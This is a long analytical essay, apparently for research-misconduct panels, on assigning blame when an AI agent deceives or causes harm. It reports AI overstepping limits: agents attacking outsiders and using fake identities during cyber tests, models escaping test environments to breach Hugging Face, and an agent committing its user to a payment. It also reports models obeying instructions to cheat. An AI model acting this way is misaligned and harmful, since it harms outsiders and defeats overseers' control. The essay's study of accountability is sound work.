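The freelancers may be innocent agents, since each may see only a small and legal part of the scheme. Normally, responsibility would then pass to whoever gave them their tasks. Here that is the AI agent, which cannot have a guilty mind in law, and the agent's user did not intend a crime. Krook adds that the developer did not foresee the agent's behaviour, and concludes that no one is responsible if the freelancers knew nothing.

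That conclusion does not follow from the user's lack of intent, because recklessness is enough for many crimes. Krook considers negligence and recklessness later, when discussing how the law might hold users responsible, but the analysis of this scenario lists the user's state of mind as "None". The user gave an agent the means to hire people, set a goal with no limits and apparently stayed away for weeks. If he knew that agents sometimes break the law to reach a goal and did not care, he was reckless. Krook may still be right about the pyramid scheme, since crimes of fraud usually require dishonesty, but the gap is much smaller for crimes without such a requirement.

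The scenario also leaves out what the user does after he discovers the scheme. If he keeps the profits and lets the meetings continue, we can blame him for knowingly allowing it, without needing a theory about AI.

Krook counts 20 outcomes, one for each of four parties in five scenarios, and finds that the party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten and is not liable in nine. This count makes the problem look larger than it is. Five of the nine concern the AI agent, and Krook argues against holding AI agents responsible. The law is also right to clear a party who is innocent, as long as someone else is liable for the crime. Whether anyone is liable in a given scenario usually depends on facts that Krook leaves open, such as what the freelancers knew.

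Another of Krook's points rests on law that has changed. When a user orders one crime and the agent commits a worse one of the same kind, Krook would hold the user liable if the user foresaw the worse crime as possible. This was the test in *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985), but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is evidence of intention but does not replace it. A panel should treat any foresight by Dr A the same way. Even if she thought on Monday that the agent might deceive someone, that would not prove she meant it to.

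Krook proposes strict liability for users who expose others to commonly known risks. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so it would leave the question of blame open.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they can leave the details to a machine. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports in one of three ways. Some delegators wrote a rule for each number on the die. Others trained the machine by choosing a set of example reports that was honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

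| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were nearly the same. In the goal condition, only the most accurate setting counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. This strict measure may exaggerate the difference, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random in the first study, so the differences there came from the method of instruction and not from the kind of person who prefers vague instructions.

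About half of the participants in the second study delegated, whichever method they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could use examples or goals, which make it easier to deny responsibility. People seem to take advantage of vagueness when it is available, but there is no sign in this study that they seek it out.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine delegates. The participants said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, and they did not request significantly more from machines than from humans. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants requested only slightly more cheating from machines.

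Human and machine delegates differed much more than the instructions they received. Humans obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the orders to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. Machines obeyed about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. Both kinds of delegate nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. The machines were older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction, which fits the principal's duty to set limits.

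A delegate's obedience affects what a dishonest principal can foresee. Someone who hints that a human assistant should cheat has to allow for a refusal. If the delegate nearly always complies, the same hint makes cheating close to certain, and a principal who knows this can less plausibly claim to have seen it as only a possibility.

The choice of delegate can also hint at what the principal intends. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose a delegate after seeing the candidates' past reports, and the principals preferred dishonest ones. They were also more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If Dr A had chosen her agent because it was known for reaching targets by cheating, that choice would be better evidence of intention than the target.

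### Shifting the blame to another person

Experiments with human delegates had already suggested that people delegate for selfish reasons. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals tended to choose the agents who gave least, so they never had to tell anyone to give little.

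Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied how much blame people avoid by delegating a decision. Four players shared 20 points. The first player could choose a fair division of five points each or an unfair one that gave the first two players nine each and the other two one each, or could leave the choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose could give up one point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

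First players who chose the unfair division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when nobody could punish, so avoiding blame was one of their motives.

In another version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die that everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. First players lost 2.98 points when the die chose unfairly, compared with 4.64 when they chose unfairly themselves. They could shift some blame to chance, but less than to a person.

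If the die happened to choose the fair division, they lost only 0.56 points. The average over both results is

0.4 × 2.98 + 0.6 × 0.56 ≈ 1.53

which is about a third of 4.64. That is not far from the 40% risk they took. What is harder to defend is that the same decision, with the same known risk, cost them more than five times as much when they were unlucky. A panel meets only the principals who were unlucky, so it is likely to judge them too harshly.

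Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility. It divides responsibility according to how much each player's decision raised the probability of the unfair result. In the main experiment, 17% of first players chose unfairly, and 40% of the second players who received the decision did. Before anyone moved, the probability of an unfair result was therefore

0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40 ≈ 0.39

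Delegating raised the probability of the unfair outcome from 39% to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raised it to 100%. By this measure, the first player bears less than 2% of the responsibility, yet received about a quarter of the punishment given to the two players. The measure predicted punishment across the experiments better than the alternatives the researchers tried. It would be a strange measure of how much blame someone deserves, because a principal counts as less responsible when other principals behave badly more often.

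People do not always delegate out of selfishness. In an experiment Kujal reports in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, people could choose whether to delegate a decision about sharing money, and those who delegated more than half the time gave away more than those who usually kept the decision. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people became more cooperative when they delegated to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. A panel therefore cannot infer a bad motive from Dr A's decision to delegate.

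### How observers judge the user of an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested a story much like Krook's. A user tells an AI system to generate money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so both could receive high scores. They gave the AI 78 and the user 45. In a second study, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47 when the user ordered the hacking, and gave the user 50 and the AI 74 when the user set only the goal.

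These ratings fit the legal distinction between an order and a goal fairly well. Other results are harder to justify. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI set the goal and a human chose to hack, the AI's blame rating was about 25, compared with 50 for the human user who had given the same instruction. When they added a developer who had skipped safety tests, ratings of the user fell, although in this version the user had also left the system unsupervised. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing.

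Observers don't always favour the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people judged errors at a bank, such as discrimination in lending. Each error came from a team of two, and the story didn't show which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants held a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a human. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the employee. Their answers suggest that they saw the AI as less free to act on its own.

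The two sets of findings are compatible, because Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen to hack, while Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause unclear. A detailed log could therefore help Dr A by making the agent's choice clear, and a missing log could hurt her, even though her own actions on Monday were the same either way.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked for a new division. One juror, who had first given the AI 15%, raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and lowered the company's from 40% to 30%.

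Jurors shifted some of the AI's fault to the user or the victim in 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, assuming the company should have taken over all of it. If everyone's share should instead have grown in proportion, the figure is 27%. Even the lower figure is troubling, because the jurors had learned nothing new about the user or the victim.

These experiments measure how people punish others and how they rate and divide blame, but people can agree on an unfair judgement, so the results cannot show what Dr A deserves. Lower blame for delegators might reflect a sound idea, that a person who freely chooses to do wrong takes on some of the responsibility, or it might only show that delegating helps people escape blame. The results are more useful as a warning about panels. Members may blame Dr A less after hearing a great deal about the developer, and they may assign her the agent's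 share after learning that they cannot blame the agent. Both effects are a further reason for a panel to settle what she did and knew before it discusses anyone else.

### What Dr A's target and deadline show

The target and the deadline do not show that Dr A intended the deception. Nothing suggests that she thought of the hospital, and honest emails would have given her what she wanted. The die-roll results do not count against her either. Only about 15% of the people who set a goal in that game were honest, but nobody could earn more than their rolls were worth without a false report, whereas Dr A may have had an honest way to reach 200.

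Giving an agent a target without limits is also weak evidence of wanting it to cheat, because honest principals often do the same. Suppose that 95% of principals who want cheating do this, and so do 80% of those who don't. Learning that Dr A did it multiplies the odds that she wanted cheating by only about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80).

Other facts could greatly change the odds. If the agent had reported on Tuesday that it could not reach 200 honestly, and Dr A had replied "find a way", a panel could reasonably read that as permission to deceive. A panel could draw a similar inference if she had already tried honest invitations with almost no success, or had removed a rule against impersonation because it slowed the agent down. If she read the complaint on Thursday and kept the participants who had joined because of the hospital's name, that would be a new fault, but only weak evidence of what she wanted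 on Monday.

The target and deadline matter more to recklessness than to intention, because such pressure makes deception more likely. But they don't show that she noticed the danger. Whether she was reckless in the Office of Research Integrity's sense depends on what she had learned from the test report, and on whether she connected it with recruitment and went ahead without caring. If she did not, the target and deadline show neither intention nor recklessness, though they could still support a finding of gross negligence in Denmark or Norway.

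## Dividing fault among users, deployers and developers

Even if a panel finds that Dr A set up her agent carelessly, others may have been careless too. She did not train the model, and she may not have chosen its default settings. The user gives the agent its task, the deployer configures it and makes it available, and the developer trains the model. In the recruitment case, Dr A is the user, her university is probably the deployer, and the company behind the model is the developer. One organisation can fill all three roles, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it tested its own models on its own computers.

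### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

Each party is culpable to the extent that it fell short of the care it owed, and another party's failure does not change how far it fell short. Even if the developer hid a serious test result, Dr A is still culpable for letting an agent write to 3,000 strangers without reading any of the messages. Culpability therefore has no fixed total to divide among the parties, unlike a $20,000 damages award, where the defendants' shares must add up to $20,000.

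Dividing blame by causal contribution doesn't help, because causal contributions don't reliably add up to 100% either. Suppose the developer could have installed a filter that would have blocked the hospital's name, and Dr A could have caught the name by reading a sample of the emails. Neither party took its precaution, though either one would have prevented the harm by itself. Each omission therefore contributed 100%, and the total is 200%.

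Now suppose that the precautions work only together, so the software has to flag a suspicious message and Dr A has to read the flag. If the developer never built the flag and Dr A never opened the page where it would have appeared, correcting either omission alone would not have prevented the harm. Each party's contribution therefore comes to zero, although both were careless.

When safeguards are partial, the increases in risk attributed to each omission can add up to more than the increase from omitting them all. Suppose the chance of harm is 4% without checks, and each of two independent checks removes three quarters of the risk. One check leaves 1% and both leave 0.25%. If the other check is already missing, each omission raises the chance of harm from 1% to 4%, or 3 percentage points. These increases add up to 6 points, but omitting both checks raises the chance by only 3.75 points,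 from 0.25% to 4%.

"It would have happened anyway" is therefore a poor defence to a charge of carelessness. A panel should also question any feeling that Dr A must be less to blame if the developer is more to blame. In a study where mock jurors had to divide a fixed amount of fault, they shifted some of the AI's share to the victim. A panel can avoid this by judging each party separately.

Another party's conduct reduces Dr A's fault only if it changed what she could reasonably know or do. A panel could therefore condemn a dozen people in full for a single harm. That would be unfair if each had made only a small slip, but the method does not require it, because a small slip remains small however bad the result.

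### Blame that lands on the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary by EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by absorbing the blame. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber car.

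The Uber case shows that someone in this position may also be at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had done something wrong, so any unfairness was in how little anyone else was blamed.

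Dr A had too much control to count as a crumple zone. She chose the task, the deadline and the mailbox, and could have required her approval for each message. The term would fit a research assistant whom she told to approve all 3,000 emails in four hours. The assistant would have had less than five seconds for each email and no power to slow the agent down. If the university then disciplined the assistant for approving the hospital emails, it would be blaming the person with the least control.

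### What each party knew, could change and told the others

A panel can list what each party knew, what it could change, and what it told the others. Every entry needs a date. A party that knew of a danger and could reduce it should have done so. If it knew but could not act, it should have told somebody who could. A party that could act but did not know may still be at fault for failing to find out.

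The third list matters because people who share work have to rely on each other. Under the "principle of trust" in German criminal law, people who divide a task may assume that the others will do their part properly unless there is a concrete reason for doubt. The Danish applicants who delegated an introduction to a consultancy benefited from a similar idea.

An assurance is a good excuse if it came from someone competent to give it and covered what went wrong. If Dr A's university told her that the agent was "approved for research use", the university may have checked only where the software stores data. She could not reasonably take the approval as a promise that the agent would be honest with strangers. An assurance is also a weaker excuse when checking would be easy and a mistake would be serious.

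A user who knows of a risk from the developer's warning and ignores it can be reckless rather than just careless. The warning also means the developer can't be blamed for keeping quiet. But it doesn't excuse a developer that could easily have made the system safer. The American Law Institute took this view of products in general in its 1998 restatement of product liability law, favoring a reasonable safer design over a warning that leaves significant risk.

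How much fault a warning shifts to the user also depends on its wording. "AI can make mistakes" shifts almost none to Dr A, because she can't tell from it what to do differently. The developer would have shifted far more by writing that the model sometimes posed as other organisations when it had a quota to fill, and that users should approve its outgoing emails. Even this warning would shift little fault to her if it reached only the university's purchasing office, or if the university had removed the approval setting.

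### The UK AI Security Institute and Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was measuring how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

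In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI set the task and deliberately gave the agents internet access. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as trusted testers are allowed to do, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt explains only part of what happened.

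Both organisations eventually accepted some fault. AISI wrote that "to some degree, our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Anthropic conceded less at first, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing agents safely. It later acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

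In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) described the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. Because AISI's earlier admission concerned the test environment rather than the model, it and Anthropic's findings do not weaken each other.

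The institute's own experiments support fault on both sides. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in simulation, adding information to the summary that the model used to keep track of its work. When they made 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays. When they also added instructions not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25.

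A ban that AISI could have written in a minute might therefore have prevented the worst of the incident, though this is uncertain because the researchers put the ban in the summary rather than in the original task. But a model that needs such a ban before it will leave a stranger alone, and sometimes ignores it, has a defect that users cannot fix. Either adding the instruction or training the model differently might have prevented most of the harm, so the contributions of AISI and the developer can add up to more than 100%.

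Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. These differences suggest that a developer's choices matter a great deal. But Anthropic's newer models were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended), so their better results do not show that Anthropic could have fixed Mythos 5 before July.

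| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Knew | Models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations | Concerning behaviour in an earlier Mythos model had emerged during internal use |
| Could change | Task, instructions, internet access and monitoring | Training, and the terms for switching off its filters |
| Told the other | Unknown | A public risk report on the earlier model; any private warning is unknown |

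AISI's knowledge is harder to excuse because it published its finding about cheating on 21 July, four days before the actions against outsiders began. But cheating on a test is quite different from deceiving strangers, and the institute wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. When its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, staff stopped all the runs within an hour. That does not look like indifference, so recklessness in the Office of Research Integrity's sense would be hard to prove.

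Whether AISI was grossly negligent is a closer question. Open internet access and disabled filters were common in tests of this kind, but a whole field can be too lax, as Judge Hand held in a case about tugs without radios. AISI wrote in August that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. If it had those controls before July, it already had a suitable precaution and did not use it in the one test where the agents attacked strangers.

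AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told to avoid such conduct. In effect, it had relied on the developers' training. The test concerned the models' skill at hacking, not their alignment, so this reliance was less circular than it sounds. But AISI's own post about cheating had given it a concrete reason to doubt the training, and under the principle of trust, such a reason is enough to end the right to rely on it.

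Anthropic's earlier warning shifts some fault to AISI, but not much. In April, Anthropic had published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about a model called Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the update acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour had emerged only in later monitored use inside the company, and that long runs with network access were hard to test quickly. AISI had evaluated Mythos Preview itself and was about as expert a reader as a developer could hope for. However, the warning concerned a different model, and AISI may not have known how Mythos 5 compared with it.

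The maintainer came closest to being a crumple zone. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had accepted the code, people might well have asked why a programmer had approved it. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test and did not know one was going on.

AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the people it had contacted. AISI also began requiring a justification for internet access and building monitoring that could block an agent during a test. By October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) was arguing that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and, eWeek reported, withheld its latest model from AISI's pre-release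 testing. If Anthropic did this because of the incident, it was an odd remedy, because it reduced outside scrutiny of a developer whose model had misbehaved.

The *Incident Report* describes decisions by an institute, but a misconduct panel judges people and would need to know who approved internet access for this exercise, when anyone last reconsidered that decision, and whether anyone objected after the post of 21 July. It would also ask who checked the faulty prompts and whether anyone read the agents' messages between 25 and 28 July. From Anthropic it would need any internal test results on Mythos 5 that resembled the attack, and a record of what the company told AISI about them. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model, so even AISI's own investigators could not supply all the evidence the panel would need about the developer.

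### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's staff had given the models a benchmark of hacking tasks, as part of what the company later described in a technical report as routine testing.

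OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off the filters it uses in its public products. Unlike AISI, it had tried to keep the models off the open internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible for the breach, but its announcement did not say that anyone at the company had been careless. Its main lesson was that "model security and safety must keep pace" with capabilities. A panel could not treat this as an admission of fault, because it is about what OpenAI should do next. AISI, by contrast, admitted that it had been slow to revisit a judgement, which identifies something that people should have done but did not.

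The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". A lack of malice does not rule out recklessness or gross negligence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Delangue also praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. That help is to OpenAI's credit, but it came after the breach.

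OpenAI was user, deployer and developer at once, so it could not blame another company for withholding information about the models. In its favour, it had attempted the precaution that AISI left out. But it had also told very capable models to find ways into computer systems and had weakened their reluctance to do so. One of the most obvious dangers was that they might try to leave the test environment.

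Whether this was recklessness depends on what the staff knew before they started. Axios noted that, only a day before its announcement, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. The Washington Post, in an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, reported that OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice that a group of models had departed from a cyber security test in the spring. If the people who ran the July test knew about either episode, they knew of a risk very similar to the one that materialised. If they had not yet discovered the spring episode, they can more easily argue that they did not know of the risk, but their monitoring is harder to defend.

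Hugging Face did not know about the test and had no warning of an attack. It could have made its systems harder to break into, and perhaps it owed that to its own users, but it did detect and stop the intrusion. No weakness in its security would make OpenAI's precautions better or worse.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and imposed strict infrastructure controls that it said would slow its research. It brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its account of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, agreed to assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, and it was unclear whether it would withdraw the complaint.

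Outside pressure made more of the facts public. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that calls for disclosure were growing. By 29 July, Fortune (2026) had confirmed that another company, Modal Labs, had found the agent in its systems, and OpenAI had acknowledged that its models got into four accounts on four other services. A panel that relied on the first announcement would have underestimated how many people were affected.

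The announcement does not state who approved the test, or whether anyone had first checked the isolation against a model as capable as the prototype. It also does not state when OpenAI discovered the activity. That date matters because Hugging Face was investigating a breach whose source OpenAI may already have known. Waiting an hour to tell Hugging Face while staff confirmed the facts would be reasonable, but waiting several days would be a separate fault, like Dr A reading the complaint and leaving her agent running.

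### Relying on another company's test environment

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. These tests were also run with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Anthropic explained in its later assessment that Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

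If the third party had assured Anthropic that the environment was offline, Anthropic would have some excuse, because the third party was competent to give that assurance and it would have covered exactly what went wrong. But Anthropic could presumably have tested the connection in a few minutes, and it knew it was about to run models with their cyber safeguards removed. A small customer without security engineers would have a much better excuse. The third party would be at fault for the misconfiguration either way.

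Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation lets employees share confidential information, which brings it closer to what a misconduct panel needs than a published summary would be. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. A panel would ask when Anthropic learned of these incidents. If Anthropic knew before 25 July, it should have told AISI, which was about to give Mythos 5 the internet access that had caused trouble elsewhere.

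In August, Meta disclosed an incident involving another organisation's cyber test of its model Muse Spark 1.1, and Google disclosed a further incident in September. Järviniemi and colleagues cite both as evidence that attacks on real targets are not confined to one developer. Because the disclosures also served as warnings, a company that ran such a test in October could no longer argue, as it could have in June, that nobody had foreseen an attack on outsiders.

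### Dr A, the university and the agent's developer

Suppose Dr A's university licensed the agent for its staff, left approval of outgoing emails off by default, and announced that the agent was approved for research use. The developer had published the test report with the 4% figure but not explained which rules the model broke.

| | Dr A | University | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew | The 4% figure | Staff could connect the agent to project mailboxes | The 4% figure and the details behind it |
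| Could change | Task, deadline, approval and number of emails | Default settings, staff training and access to mailboxes | Training and built-in limits |
| Told the others | Nothing before Thursday | "Approved for research use" | The 4% figure without the details |

Dr A is at fault on these facts, whatever the panel thinks of the others. She could have switched approval on, and the university's announcement did not suggest that she could leave it off. She is slightly less at fault because approval was off by default, and people reasonably assume that an employer has thought about the settings it provides. The university was careless if it left approval off without considering what the agent could do with a mailbox. Its defence is stronger if it had trained its staff and told them to switch approval on for messages to outsiders.

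The developer's fault depends on what details it left out. If the broken rules were trivial, leaving out the details did no harm. If the model had impersonated other organisations to meet targets, the developer withheld the fact most likely to have stopped Dr A. The developer's fault would then be serious. Dr A's would be somewhat smaller because she knew less, not because any blame had passed to the developer.

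The verdict would change more if the university had told her that it had tested the agent on recruitment and limited it to an approved text. She could then reasonably have let it run with only an occasional check, and if the limit did not exist, most of the fault for the hospital emails would lie with the university. If the developer had instead warned her plainly about impersonation and she had gone ahead without caring, she would be reckless. The developer would still have to explain why it sold an agent that impersonated people, if a simple limit would have prevented it.

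A misconduct body can usually judge only Dr A. It has no power over the developer, and the university may itself be running the investigation, which gives it a reason to prefer a finding that she alone was at fault. The panel should therefore include people from outside the university and record what the university and the developer failed to do. It cannot punish either of them, and it should not increase Dr A's penalty to compensate.

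## Proving fault and grading the response

When the evidence about Dr A is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. The American rules put most of the burden of proof on the institution. The Norwegian rules also require stronger proof of the facts.

### Who has to prove what

In the United States, the institution or HHS must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. If a committee thinks Dr A is just as likely to have known of the risk as not, it has to clear her.

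The respondent must prove, to the same standard, any mitigating factors and any affirmative defence, meaning facts that would defeat the charge even if the institution's case were true. She does not have to prove honest error to that standard. The regulation, reprinted in the Office of Research Integrity's guidance, requires a committee to give "due consideration" to credible evidence of honest error when it decides whether the institution has proved its case. If Dr A blames a misread email for the hospital's name, she should produce the email, but it is enough if her evidence makes a mistake at least as likely as recklessness.

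"The agent did it by itself" is a poor defence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. That law is about liability, but a misconduct committee should also reject the argument, because the agent's autonomy does not show what Dr A knew or how careful she was.

Recklessness has several elements, and a committee can go wrong by considering them one at a time. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that Dr A knew of the relevant risk on Monday and, if she did, a 70% chance that she was indifferent to it. Each element is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is only

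0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The US rule requires proof of "the allegation", so a committee should finally ask whether its account of Dr A's Monday, taken as a whole, is more likely true than not.

Norway requires a clear preponderance of probability for the facts behind a misconduct finding, as Granskingsutvalget explained in the case of the six invented references. The regulation does not express this standard as a percentage. The standard applies to facts, such as whether Dr A read the report, but does not obviously apply to the judgement that her carelessness was gross. If the agent's log and settings show what happened, the higher standard may make little difference.

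### Missing logs

Under the US rule, destroying research records is evidence of misconduct if the institution proves that the respondent did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Refusing to hand over records that the respondent claims to have is also evidence of misconduct.

If Dr A deleted the agent's log after her university told her about an allegation, the deletion would count against her, provided the log was a research record. If she deleted it on Thursday, when she had seen only a recipient's complaint, this rule might not apply, though a committee could still ask why she did it. If the software automatically erases logs after 30 days, she has not destroyed anything by failing to notice the setting. But if she knows about both the allegation and the setting and lets the log disappear, a committee could reasonably call that knowing destruction. The university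 should copy the log on the day the allegation arrives.

The 2005 rule also covered some respondents who could have kept records but did not. The current wording does not mention them, so a principal who switched logging off at the start is in a better position than one who deleted a log later. Unfortunately, this gives principals an incentive to switch logging off. A committee can reduce that incentive by asking why a principal did so, since the answer may show that she did not want to know what the agent was doing.

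### Evidence of the principal's state of mind

The Office of Research Integrity names several sources of evidence about a respondent's state of mind. Most have a close counterpart when the delegate is an AI agent.

| Evidence ORI names | Counterpart for an agent | What it may show about the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from the time | Prompts and later instructions | What she asked for, including hints |
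| Hard drives and metadata | Dated history of permissions and approval settings | Whether she chose a setting, left the default or removed a safeguard |
| Successive versions of manuscripts and figures | Drafts, messages and alerts that she opened | What she had seen before the harm |
| Interviews with witnesses | Interviews with colleagues and technical staff | Spoken warnings and earlier incidents |
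| Written responses to the inquiry | Her account, compared with login times | Whether her story fits the record |

ORI also lists signs that a respondent acted intentionally and knowingly. One is a set of falsifications that all support the same hypothesis, since honest mistakes would probably not all favor one. This inference is unreliable when the work is delegated, because an agent that has to find 200 participants will tend to take shortcuts that raise the number, whatever its principal wanted. Another sign is an altered image, because altering one is a deliberate act, but an agent can do this without being asked to. A committee therefore has to rely less on the pattern of false results and more on what the principal gave the agent and what output she saw.

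An alert that Dr A opened is good evidence that she knew what it said. An unopened alert may show that she failed to monitor the agent, which matters to gross negligence, but it shows knowledge only if she had a good idea of what was in it. If she received 400 alerts a day, she may have taken in little even from the ones she opened.

Earlier incidents can be stronger evidence than a test report. If the same agent had misled someone in October and Dr A had written the apology, she could hardly deny that she knew it might deceive people. An incident in a colleague's project counts only if she had heard about it.

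Yao would use the log of exchanges between user and agent as the main evidence of where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. It is easy to find where the agent departed from its task because it never asked him about the sponsorship.

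A misconduct panel could similarly use Dr A's log to check when the hospital's name first appeared and whether she had seen it. But Yao developed this approach for liability, partly because a user's intention is hard to prove from a vague instruction, and a misconduct panel still has to consider Dr A's state of mind. Even if the agent left the authorised task at the first email, she may still be at fault for making that likely.

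### Asking the agent, and running it again

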